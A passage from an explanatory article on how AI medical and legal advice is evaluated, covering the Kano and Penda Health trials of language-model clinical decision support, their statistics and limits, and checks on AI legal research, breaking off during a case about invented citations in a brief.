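OpenAI was therefore right that the format matters, but the models' measured results got worse when they could answer freely. All the errors in the last row were recommendations to see a doctor soon, typically the same day. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The graders had to reduce this to one level and chose "within 24–48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered most of them safe and disagreed that the asthma case needed an emergency department. So the 52%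 is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

About 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. A physician can reasonably call such advice safe, because a physician would know how to follow it. The patient still has to take the reading, interpret it and act on it, and the Oxford participants lost most of the correct answers when the decision passed to them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose tests in which scripted patients answer the model's questions. These would show whether the model uses the answers well, but only tests with real users can show whether people go to hospital when the advice calls for it.

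## The Kano study: four checks on the same patients

In early 2025, health workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, asked a language model for advice about real patients, whereas the Oxford participants had only imagined their symptoms. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues checked the resulting treatment plans in four ways in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026). Academic physicians who read the records afterwards thought the advice had clearly improved the plans, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement.

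### Two plans for every patient

The health workers had three-year diplomas in community health. People with this training are often the main providers of care in rural Nigeria. After seeing a patient, the health worker wrote a note with the symptoms, findings, diagnosis and treatment plan. The clinic's software sent the note to o1-mini, an OpenAI model from September 2024, according to the trial's registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025). The model replied with brief advice, and the health worker could revise the plan.

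In one example, a patient had a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. The health worker planned to give her naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. The model's advice was to measure the pressure again, treat it if it was still high, and weigh the risks of naproxen.

A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient independently, wrote a separate plan and provided the treatment. For ethical reasons, nobody acted on the health workers' plans. That evening or the next day, the physician rated the original and revised plans, labelled A and B, without knowing which was which.

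The study covered 660 visits. For the first few weeks, a software error meant that physicians always saw the original plan first. Physicians tended to judge the first plan more harshly, so the researchers discarded those ratings. That left 491 visits with properly randomized labels, and the results include ratings for 450 of them. Checks that did not depend on the ratings could use all 660 visits.

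The health workers changed their prescriptions after 54% of visits, their diagnoses after 41% and their test orders after 33%. They reported that the advice had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. They reported a medical error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, although 56% of the workers agreed in a final survey that its advice had contained errors. They had to explain in writing any error they reported during a visit, which may have discouraged them from reporting.

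The table gives a main result from each check. The 95% intervals come from the paper's standard errors.

| Check | Problem with the plan | Original plans | Change after AI advice, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating by the on-site physician (450 patients) | Any treatment error | 64% | −0.9 (−4.0 to 2.2) |
| Similarity to that physician's plan (660 patients) | Lacks a drug the physician prescribed | 66% | −1.4 (−3.0 to 0.2) |
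| Laboratory tests (1,416 pairs of patient and condition) | Wrong treatment for the condition | 7.4% | −0.4 (−1.2 to 0.4) |
| Review by academic physicians (59 selected patients) | Any treatment error | 63% | −15.8 (−24.4 to −7.2) |

### What the on-site physicians found

The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, so the model had plenty to correct. The interval rules out a reduction of more than about four points, which is good evidence that the effect was small, at least as these physicians judged it.

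An "error" could be anything from forgetting to recommend rest to choosing entirely the wrong drugs, so the physicians also estimated how much healthy life the patient would lose under each plan. Their scale had reference points. For an adult, these included 2.5 hours lost for an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, nine weeks for failing to treat uncomplicated malaria, and 23 years for failing to give the right antibiotics for septic shock. The average loss fell by 147 hours from about 1,018, but the interval runs from a decrease of 840 hours to an increase of 545. A few very dangerous errors can dominate such an average, so it is a poor measure of the typical patient's loss.

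The advice did reduce some omissions. The share of plans that lacked a necessary medication fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, and the share that lacked care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. The number of tests that physicians considered useless rose from about 8 to 10 per 100 patients. Chance could explain one or two of these results, because the researchers examined many measures. Before the study began, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) filed an analysis plan that named four main outcomes: any error, severe error, which plan was better, and correct treatment of the tested conditions. None of the four changed significantly in the physicians' ratings or the laboratory check.

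When the physicians guessed which plan AI had helped with, they were right 58% of the time. They rated plans more favourably when they believed AI had helped, so bias against AI is unlikely to have hidden any benefit from it.

For the second check, two of the researchers grouped equivalent drugs and diagnoses without knowing whose plan they came from, then compared the health workers' plans with the physician's. 81% of the original plans included a drug the physician had not prescribed, and that share fell by 1.1 percentage points in the revised plans. The average number of such drugs rose slightly, from 1.68 to 1.73 per patient. The diagnoses also changed little.

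### What the laboratory tests found

Unlike the first two checks, a blood or urine test does not depend on the physician being right. Research staff offered tests to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not the physician had ordered any. They screened patients of all ages for malaria, women and girls aged seven or older for urinary tract infections, and adults for anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells. Patients without relevant symptoms counted as not having the condition unless a physician's test showed otherwise.

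The researchers could then count how many patients with and without each condition would have been tested under each plan:

| Plan | Malaria: with (of 15) | Malaria: without (of 560) | Urinary infection: with (of 15) | Urinary infection: without (of 339) | Anaemia: with (of 49) | Anaemia: without (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health worker, original | 13 | 300 | 2 | 25 | 4 | 37 |
| Health worker, revised | 12 | 278 | 3 | 38 | 5 | 60 |
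| On-site physician | 9 | 129 | 3 | 11 | 4 | 16 |

For malaria, the model's advice removed 22 unnecessary tests. It also led to one missed case, though the advice was not really at fault. It was to make sure that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

For anaemia, the revised plans added 24 tests and found one more case. Testing 24 more adults at random would have found two or three cases on average, and one or none about a quarter of the time. So the model may have been no worse than random selection, but there is no sign that it could tell which patients were anaemic. The 14 extra urine tests found one more infection. At 50 cents each, they cost $7 in total, which could be worthwhile if treating the infection spares the patient a serious illness.

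### What the academic reviewers found

For the fourth check, three physicians from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano reviewed the written records. All three had four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine. Two of them reviewed each case, again without knowing which plan was which. They also saw the on-site physician's note and the test results.

The researchers chose 59 patients whose original plan the on-site physician had rated as very harmful, or whose two plans had received very different ratings. The academics' 15.8-point reduction therefore can't be applied to all 660 visits. The fairer comparison is with the on-site physicians' ratings of the same 59 patients:

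| Effect of AI advice, in points (95% interval) | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 (−24.4 to −7.2) | −3.6 (−13.0 to 5.8) |
| Plans that risk long-term harm | −8.4 (−13.5 to −3.3) | −6.5 (−14.3 to 1.3) |
| Revised plan judged less harmful, minus original judged less harmful | +25.4 (12.5 to 38.3) | −7.1 (−30.4 to 16.2) |

By the academics' count, the advice removed a quarter of the flawed plans. By the on-site physicians' count, it removed about one in 25.

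With only 59 patients, some of this gap could be chance. Assuming the two sets of ratings are independent, the difference is statistically clear for which plan was less harmful and borderline for errors. The groups hardly differed on long-term harm. The on-site physicians' interval there only just includes zero, so they may have seen some of the same benefit but had too few cases to establish it.

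The groups also disagreed about individual plans. The on-site physician and each academic reviewer agreed barely more than chance would predict on whether a plan would cause short-term harm (kappa below 0.06).

### Why a better record may not mean better care

The model could read only what the health worker had written. If the note records a blood pressure of 163/107 and the plan doesn't address it, the model can point this out, and a later reviewer will see that the revised plan is better. But suppose a woman with a headache has also been exhausted for two months, and the health worker never asks about it. The note lists a headache and the plan includes a painkiller, so nothing looks inconsistent. The model might add advice about fluids and warning signs, which would make the record more complete but leave her anaemia undetected.

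Researchers who study the quality of care knew about this weakness before language models. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care*, Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) assessed doctors with unannounced standardized patients, who are people trained to present a particular illness. They did this because medical records do not always reveal important differences in performance. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* notes that in developing countries, record reviews correlate poorly with how practitioners treat standardized patients.

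To test how much the sparse notes mattered, Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health worker's account of the symptoms and examination with the physician's and ran the model again. Its advice on laboratory tests improved. Recommendations that would bring the testing plan closer to the physician's rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that would move it further away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Its advice on prescriptions did not detectably improve. Missing information therefore explains some, but not most, of the model's poor performance.

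Missing information can't fully explain why the academics were more impressed either, because they also had the on-site physician's note. When the researchers read the cases, the difference seemed to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model had been prompted to give high blood pressure low priority and address it only alongside signs of a severe heart condition, but its advice still changed these patients' plans. The academics gave the changes more credit than the on-site physicians did.

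Abaluck and colleagues offer two explanations. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. Alternatively, the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them. A patient who came about her leg, for example, might not take a daily pill for years to prevent a stroke. Both groups could be right, since the academics were judging the treatment and the on-site physicians were judging whether a particular patient would benefit from it. Measuring the patients' blood pressure several months after treatment would help settle the question.

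### Whether health workers filtered out bad advice

Hospitals and developers often rely on a human to catch an AI's mistakes. To see whether the health workers caught them, Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether following each recommendation would bring the plan closer to the physician's, and then check whether the health worker had followed it.

The model recommended 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear direction. Health workers followed 34% of the changes. Of those they followed, 58% brought the plan closer to the physician's, barely better than the 53% expected if they had chosen at random.

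The average hides differences between types of advice, which can be calculated from the paper's counts:

| Type of recommendation | Followed when it led closer to the physician's plan | Followed when it led further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Symptoms and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

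Health workers filtered prescriptions and advice for patients fairly well, but not laboratory tests. The overall figure looks worse partly because they seldom followed recommendations about the patient's symptoms and examination, whether good or bad, and many of the useful recommendations were of this kind. Random mistakes in GPT-5's labels would also make the filtering look weaker than it was.

Even their better filtering of prescriptions achieved little. For every ten patients, they followed about 2.5 prescription changes that brought the plan closer to the physician's and 1.5 that moved it further away. That is a net gain of one, while the ten original plans differed from the physicians' by about 27 drugs. For tests, they followed slightly more changes that moved the plan away from the physician's than changes that brought it closer.

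More highly trained users seem to filter better. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its sources. They switched to the AI's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, but abandoned their own answer only 35% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians also chose selectively among a model's recommendations and made very few harmful changes.

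Persuasive errors can still mislead trained people. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the AI's sources seemed to support its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

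### Which findings survive the objections

A stronger model could change every effect size in the study. In the paper's World Bank edition, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that AI support for frontline health workers is not yet a public health priority in poorer countries. That is reasonable for o1-mini with this prompt, but too broad for the models available now. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave models a clinician's draft that omitted the correct diagnosis. The omission made GPT-4o 30 points less likely to list the correct diagnosis, but GPT-5 only 2 to 4 points less likely at its higher reasoning settings, and it hardly affected Gemini 3 Pro. The model in Kano always saw the health worker's draft, which might mislead a newer model less easily.

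This objection applies less to the disagreement between the two groups of physicians, because both groups judged the same pairs of plans. A newer model could narrow the gap by giving advice that everyone considers good, but a developer couldn't find that out from a review of the records alone. Health workers could also remain reluctant to follow up on symptoms, since even a better model can't make them ask the questions it suggests.

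In slides presenting early results, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) point out that health workers at the two clinics were better trained than average and knew nobody would act on their plans, and that the study took place outside malaria season. The health workers would also normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. These facts make the effect sizes hard to apply elsewhere, especially for malaria. Only 2.6% of the screened patients had it, so skipping malaria tests was fairly safe, but following the same advice in the rainy season could miss many more cases. The explanation for the divergence is not specific to these clinics, but 59 patients and three academic reviewers are too few to show how large the divergence would be elsewhere.

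The on-site physicians also made mistakes. They ordered tests for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia, and they would have tested fewer of the malaria cases than the health workers did. This weakens the ratings, the similarity check and the analysis of filtering, which all use the physician's judgement as the reference standard. Random mistakes probably would not hide a large benefit, though. If physicians misjudged one plan in five at random, a true 10-point reduction in errors would still appear as about 6 points, which is outside the interval for their ratings. A shared bias is more worrying, because if the physicians consistently undervalued treatment for high blood pressure, they could have missed the advice's main benefit.

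The laboratory results avoid that problem but cover only three conditions, none of which is high blood pressure. There was almost no room to improve the detection of malaria, because the health workers had already ordered tests for 13 of the 15 patients who had it. The anaemia result is the most robust. The original plans missed 45 of 49 cases and the revised plans missed 44, and these counts don't depend on physicians' opinions of the plans.

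None of the four checks could measure whether patients recovered, because the health workers' plans never reached the patients. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that a larger trial in Kenya, in which clinicians did act on a model's advice, again found better-rated care but no clear improvement in outcomes.

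## The Penda trial: better-rated care, no clear change in outcomes

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where a language model checks clinicians' work during visits. Unlike in Kano, patients received care that the model had influenced, so researchers in two 2025 studies could follow them and count how many did badly.

### How AI Consult works

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. The officer types notes into an electronic record during the visit. Each time she finishes a section, such as the diagnosis, a program called AI Consult sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o along with a summary of the relevant guidelines. The program then shows a green mark for no concerns, a yellow mark for a moderate concern, which she can open or ignore, or a red mark for a serious one, which she has to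 acknowledge before continuing. She makes all final decisions.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient with tonsillitis whose blood test also showed anaemia. The officer had recorded only the tonsillitis, but added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis after AI Consult flagged the low haemoglobin.

In an earlier version of the tool, officers had to click a button to get advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from the summer of 2024. They found harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, a risk in the officer's first notes had disappeared completely from the final version. The tool removed risks more often than it introduced them, but not by a wide margin. Penda released the automatic version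 in January 2025.

### The first study: 39,849 visits

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the new version's release. From January 30 to April 18, 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics had AI Consult. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to grade a random sample of 5,666 visits. They read each record without knowing whether the clinician had AI Consult, or even that the study was about AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover visits from March onward, after a month for clinicians to get used to the tool:

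| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors (95% interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22 to 41) | 11 |
| Tests | 10% (1 to 19) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18) | 14 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them graded the same visit, their agreement (kappa) was between 0.22 and 0.29, lower than the 0.36 estimated for HealthBench. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference between groups rather than create one, so it doesn't undermine the result. A greater concern, as in Kano, is that fuller notes can look like better care. AI Consult prompts for missing details, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters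 long with the tool and 490 without it. Errors also fell most in the history, the part that fuller notes would improve most directly. A longer history may mean that the officer asked the patient an extra question, or only that she wrote down an answer she would otherwise have left out of the note.

Grading by two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, showed a larger improvement than the physicians' grading, with 22% and 19% fewer treatment errors respectively. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because AI Consult is itself a language model that assesses notes, so notes revised in response to its feedback may also get better ratings from other models.

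With access to the tool alone, treatment errors fell by only 4% in the first month, and the confidence interval included no change. Officers often ignored red warnings, so Penda began coaching those who had the tool and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues at resolving the warnings. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning then fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group, where the software recorded warnings but did not display them. The main results therefore measure the tool and the coaching together.

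### Why the first study could not settle the effect on patients

Penda's staff routinely phone patients eight days after a visit. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 61% of patients in each group did not answer, and those who answered may not have been typical. Even if they were, a study would need roughly 24,000 answers per group to detect such a small difference reliably, and this one had fewer than 8,000.

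Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Of those who received a drug the physicians judged inappropriate, 7.9% sought further care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate drugs. Someone who wanted an antibiotic and got one has little reason to try another clinic, even if the drug was useless. Counting visits elsewhere as failures could therefore make inappropriate prescribing look like better care.

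OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis. By then, Penda had begun a trial with PATH, a global health nonprofit, to measure patients' outcomes.

### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April 22 and July 16, 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI contributed computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

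The researchers randomized the 103 clinical officers instead of the patients, assigning 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. In this design, called a cluster-randomized trial, each officer's patients form a cluster and are all in the same trial group. An officer who used the tool for only some patients could have applied what she learned from it to the others.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety event, anything from a missed diagnosis to death. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned on days 3 and 14, and kept trying if nobody answered. They lost touch with fewer than 1% of patients. Two physicians from a panel of six Kenyan family doctors then judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group,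 and a third decided if they could not agree.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Because treatment failure was rare, this means roughly 23% fewer failures with the tool, with an interval from 45% fewer to 8% more.

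### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

News coverage of the trial could give readers opposite impressions. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw failure rates, which were slightly worse with AI. WEMU reports the adjusted figure, a 23% decrease in failures.

Both can be correct if the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. In this invented example, the tool reduces failures at both clinics, but most of the patients who get it attend the clinic where failures are common:

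| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 68 of 3,000 (2.3%) | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) |

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic gives the right answer here, because the totals mix the effect of the tool with the difference between the clinics.

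The clinic mix in the trial was also uneven. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. With only about six officers per clinic, chance can easily put most of a busy clinic's officers in one group. The first study had avoided this by splitting the clinicians evenly within each clinic.

The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model. The model also allows for differences between officers, so a few officers in the AI group with unusually many failures would affect the adjusted figure less than they affect the raw total. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because clinics averaged only about 12 failures each and the method pulls such uncertain estimates toward the overall average.

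### What the reviewers saw in the notes

The panel of family doctors also graded the notes from 2,000 visits and again rated the care given with AI Consult higher. The odds ratios for a better rating were 1.74 for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for the completeness of the note, all well beyond what chance would explain. An odds ratio of 1.74 means that if half of the diagnoses made without the tool earned at least a given rating, about 64% of those made with it would.

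As in the first study, these ratings depend on the written record. Officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into their notes, so some of the higher ratings may reflect the model's wording. The researchers also counted particular actions, which are less sensitive to how well an officer writes:

| Action | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed antibiotics to a patient with a fever | 76% | 79% |
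| Newly diagnosed high blood pressure in an adult | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Started treatment after that diagnosis | 17% | 24% |
| Diagnosed malnutrition in an assessed child under five | 38% | 36% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the first and last rows cover only a few hundred patients. But the figures on high blood pressure, a common condition that primary care often misses, cover nearly 5,600 adults. They show no sign that AI Consult helped officers find it, even though diagnoses were rated better overall.

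The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. It considered 49% of them definitely safe and appropriate, 42% mostly so, 4% neutral and 4.2% (42 warnings) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed 20% of the warnings fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all. The panel thought the officer's decision about how far to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases, so it must often have objected to officers following a warning only partly.

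In the panel's view, the trial measured the effect of advice that was mostly good but that officers usually did not follow in full. That is still the effect a clinic would get by installing the tool. A trial that required officers to follow the advice might find a larger benefit, but they would also have to follow the unsafe advice.

### Why outcomes are a costly check

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and the approximate number of patients they then need in each group is:

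patients per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, and 7.84 reflects 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for significance. As an illustration, suppose AI Consult really lowers treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%:

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800 patients per group

That total does not allow for clustering. One officer's patients share her strengths and weaknesses, so 90 of them provide less information than 90 patients of different officers. Agweyu and colleagues multiplied their own target by 1.5 for this reason and allowed for losing 10% of patients. The same allowances would raise the total here to about 36,000 patients, or 400 officers with 90 patients each. On these assumptions, 103 officers would be too few however many patients each one saw.

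The researchers had planned to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which requires far fewer people than detecting a smaller fall. If the true fall was from 2.0% to 1.5%, their trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

Hospitalizations and deaths matter more to patients than return visits, but they are even rarer. There were 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with either a large benefit or nearly double the odds of serious harm. The reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool, but the researchers acknowledge that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting a 25% reduction in such events would take about 120,000 patients, even before allowing for clustering. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told WEMU that a trial would need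 about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Expert grades require far fewer patients because reviewers find errors in so many visits. By the same formula, about 750 graded visits per group would be enough to detect the first study's fall in treatment errors from 57% to 49%. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in choosing what to measure. Some results are easy to attribute to the model, while others, such as deaths, matter more to patients but have many other causes.

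### No benefit, or one the trial could not see

The trial made a large short-term benefit unlikely, but a small one is still quite possible. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, presents the trial as showing "no benefit over standard care", though it could not show that the benefit is zero. The raw failure rates and the unchanged treatment of particular conditions do support that reading, as does the Kano study, where the records looked better but physicians who had met the patients did not rate the care as better.

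A small benefit would be unsurprising in primary care. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, argues in the University of Birmingham announcement that even a meaningful improvement in clinical reasoning may barely change patients' results. Penda's care was also better than average before the trial. According to Korom and colleagues, an earlier system of automatic reminders and other efforts had raised the clinics' adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%.

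The comparison group may also have benefited from AI. The trial began four days after the first study ended, so some officers without the tool may have used it in the preceding months. Korom and colleagues found that officers with AI Consult gradually received fewer red warnings on their first attempt, which suggests they had learned to avoid common mistakes. One clinician also described a "ripple effect" on colleagues who did not have the tool. Earlier learning or influence from colleagues would make the two groups more alike and the tool look less useful.

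Some benefits would take longer than 14 days to appear. WEMU describes how the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. An AI Consult warning about his fast heartbeat led her to check his heart, and she heard a whoosh. A specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. Without the warning she would have sent him home, and if his cold had cleared up within two weeks, his treatment would have counted as a success in the trial. The same applies to the anaemia that the tool caught in the patient with tonsillitis. The short follow-up can't explain the results for high blood pressure, though, because officers would have recorded extra diagnoses on the day of the visit, even though complications take years to develop.

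The evidence fits a small benefit somewhat better than no benefit, mainly because of the adjusted estimate, but it doesn't settle the question. A clinic may not need certainty, because GPT-4o cost only about four cents per patient. The statistical model's average estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If five is right, each failure avoided cost about $8 in model fees. Even if the tool prevents no failures, it may pay for itself, because spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group. However, the researchers had not planned the spending analysis, and neither figure includes the cost of staff and software. For a tool this cheap, the possibility of rare harm is a better reason for caution than the lack of a proven benefit.

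Agweyu and colleagues say their results apply to one moment in the technology's development, and a newer model would probably give better advice than GPT-4o. But it would face the same limits if officers followed only part of its advice and most patients recovered anyway.

### Other trials that measured outcomes

Researchers can detect an effect with far fewer people if everyone in the trial has symptoms that could improve. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a trial by Heinz and colleagues of a generative AI therapy chatbot. Among adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, symptoms fell more in those who used the chatbot than in those on a waiting list. This is more direct evidence of a health benefit than either Penda study provides, but a waiting list is easy to outperform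 because people on it receive no attention and know that their treatment hasn't begun. The trial therefore doesn't show that the chatbot works as well as a therapist.

Small trials can also measure outcomes other than health. Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, randomly assigned 45 dialysis patients in South Korea to a chatbot that used their own clinical data, a general chatbot or ordinary care. After four weeks, patients with the personalized chatbot reported fewer unmet needs for information about drugs and diet than those with the general one (2.93 against 3.86 on a five-point scale). The difference between the personalized chatbot and ordinary care was not significant. Only 14 people per group completed the trial, which was a pilot for a larger one.

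The strongest result for AI advice to clinicians comes from a system that reads electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and warns the physician if a hospital patient has a high risk of dying. The system isn't a language model. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomized trial of it with 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. That is about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, close to the five fewer treatment failures estimated at Penda.

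The heart trial detected an effect partly because deaths among its patients were about twice as common as treatment failures at Penda, and because the trial followed patients for 90 days instead of 14. It also randomized individual patients, which avoided most of the information loss from clustering. The benefit was mainly among patients the system had classified as high-risk, whose death rate fell by about 31%. A language-model trial could copy this approach by enrolling only patients with a substantial risk of a bad outcome. *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes*, a trial planned by the MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup, would test ChatGPT-5 as an adviser to clinicians treating critically ill patients, including people with sepsis and shock.

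TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a first study of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, which interviewed 98 patients before they saw a doctor in Boston. Supervising clinicians never had to stop a conversation for safety, but the study did not test whether patients' health improved. Google has since begun a nationwide US trial that compares AI-supported visits with ordinary ones, according to Portfolio's *Meglepő klinikai vizsgálat* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

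## Court filings, invented citations and client outcomes

Penda's researchers could phone patients after two weeks and ask how they were. A lawsuit can last for years, and many legal problems never reach a court, so people who check AI's legal answers mostly check the text rather than what happened to the client. Some of these checks take seconds, but lawyers keep filing briefs that would have failed them.

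### Five checks on one answer

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI research on US law, includes a public sample question about whether a Virginia freight company can stop paying rent on two refrigerated trailers. The company chose the trailers from a manufacturer, and a finance company bought them and leased them to it for 60 months at $2,200 a month each. Four months after delivery, both compressors failed. The manufacturer then went bankrupt and its warranty became worthless, so the freight company stopped paying.

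One model's answer is no. It cites section 8.2A-407 of the Virginia Code, under which a business that leases equipment in this way can't take back its promise to pay once it has accepted the equipment. A reader can check such an answer at five levels:

| Question | What can settle it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Do the cited cases and statutes exist? | A database search | Seconds |
| Do they say what the answer claims? | Reading them | A minute for a short statute, 20 minutes for a 5,000-word court opinion |
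| Are they still good law? | A citator, which lists how later courts treated a case | Seconds for a warning, longer to interpret it |
| Does the argument fit the facts? | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Possibly hours |
| Is the client better off? | The result, compared with what another choice would have brought | Months or years, and often never |

The first four rows are based on *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from the nonprofit Free Law Project. The times are estimates that assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

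Software can already check a whole brief for invented cases. Free Law Project's service compares citations with more than 18 million in its database. According to *From Chat to Work* (Dickason, 2026), LexisNexis sells a tool that also reports how later courts have treated each case. Such reports can be wrong. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues) cites a study that found that commercial citators, the services that produce these reports, frequently disagreed with each other and made some "egregious errors".

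Reading the cases costs much more. For JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues valued lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour if they came from partner firms and $125 if they were recruited through a data company. At 20 minutes each, reading 20 opinions takes nearly seven hours, worth about $830 at the lower rate and $6,700 at the higher one. The California Court of Appeal (2025) ruled that no court filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified, so lawyers can't skip this work by buying software.

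It is harder to look up whether the argument fits the facts. The model's answer about the trailers assumes that the freight company accepted them, because it "operated them for roughly four months" before they failed. The question says only that they failed four months after delivery. The assumption is probably right, but a lawyer would ask the client to confirm it.

Even if the answer is correct, the company still owes about $240,000 over the rest of the lease for trailers that can't keep food cold. It could pay for repairs itself, or offer the finance company a smaller sum to end the lease. The statute doesn't determine which option would leave the company better off.

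### A brief with 16 invented quotations

Robert Fletcher sued the lender Bridgecrest and the credit bureau Experian, alleging that a thief had taken out a car loan in his name. The trial judge concluded that Fletcher's lawyer had not even minimally investigated this claim, and ordered Fletcher's side to pay about $33,000 of the defendants' legal fees. Fletcher's side appealed to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, where another lawyer at the same firm signed the reply brief.

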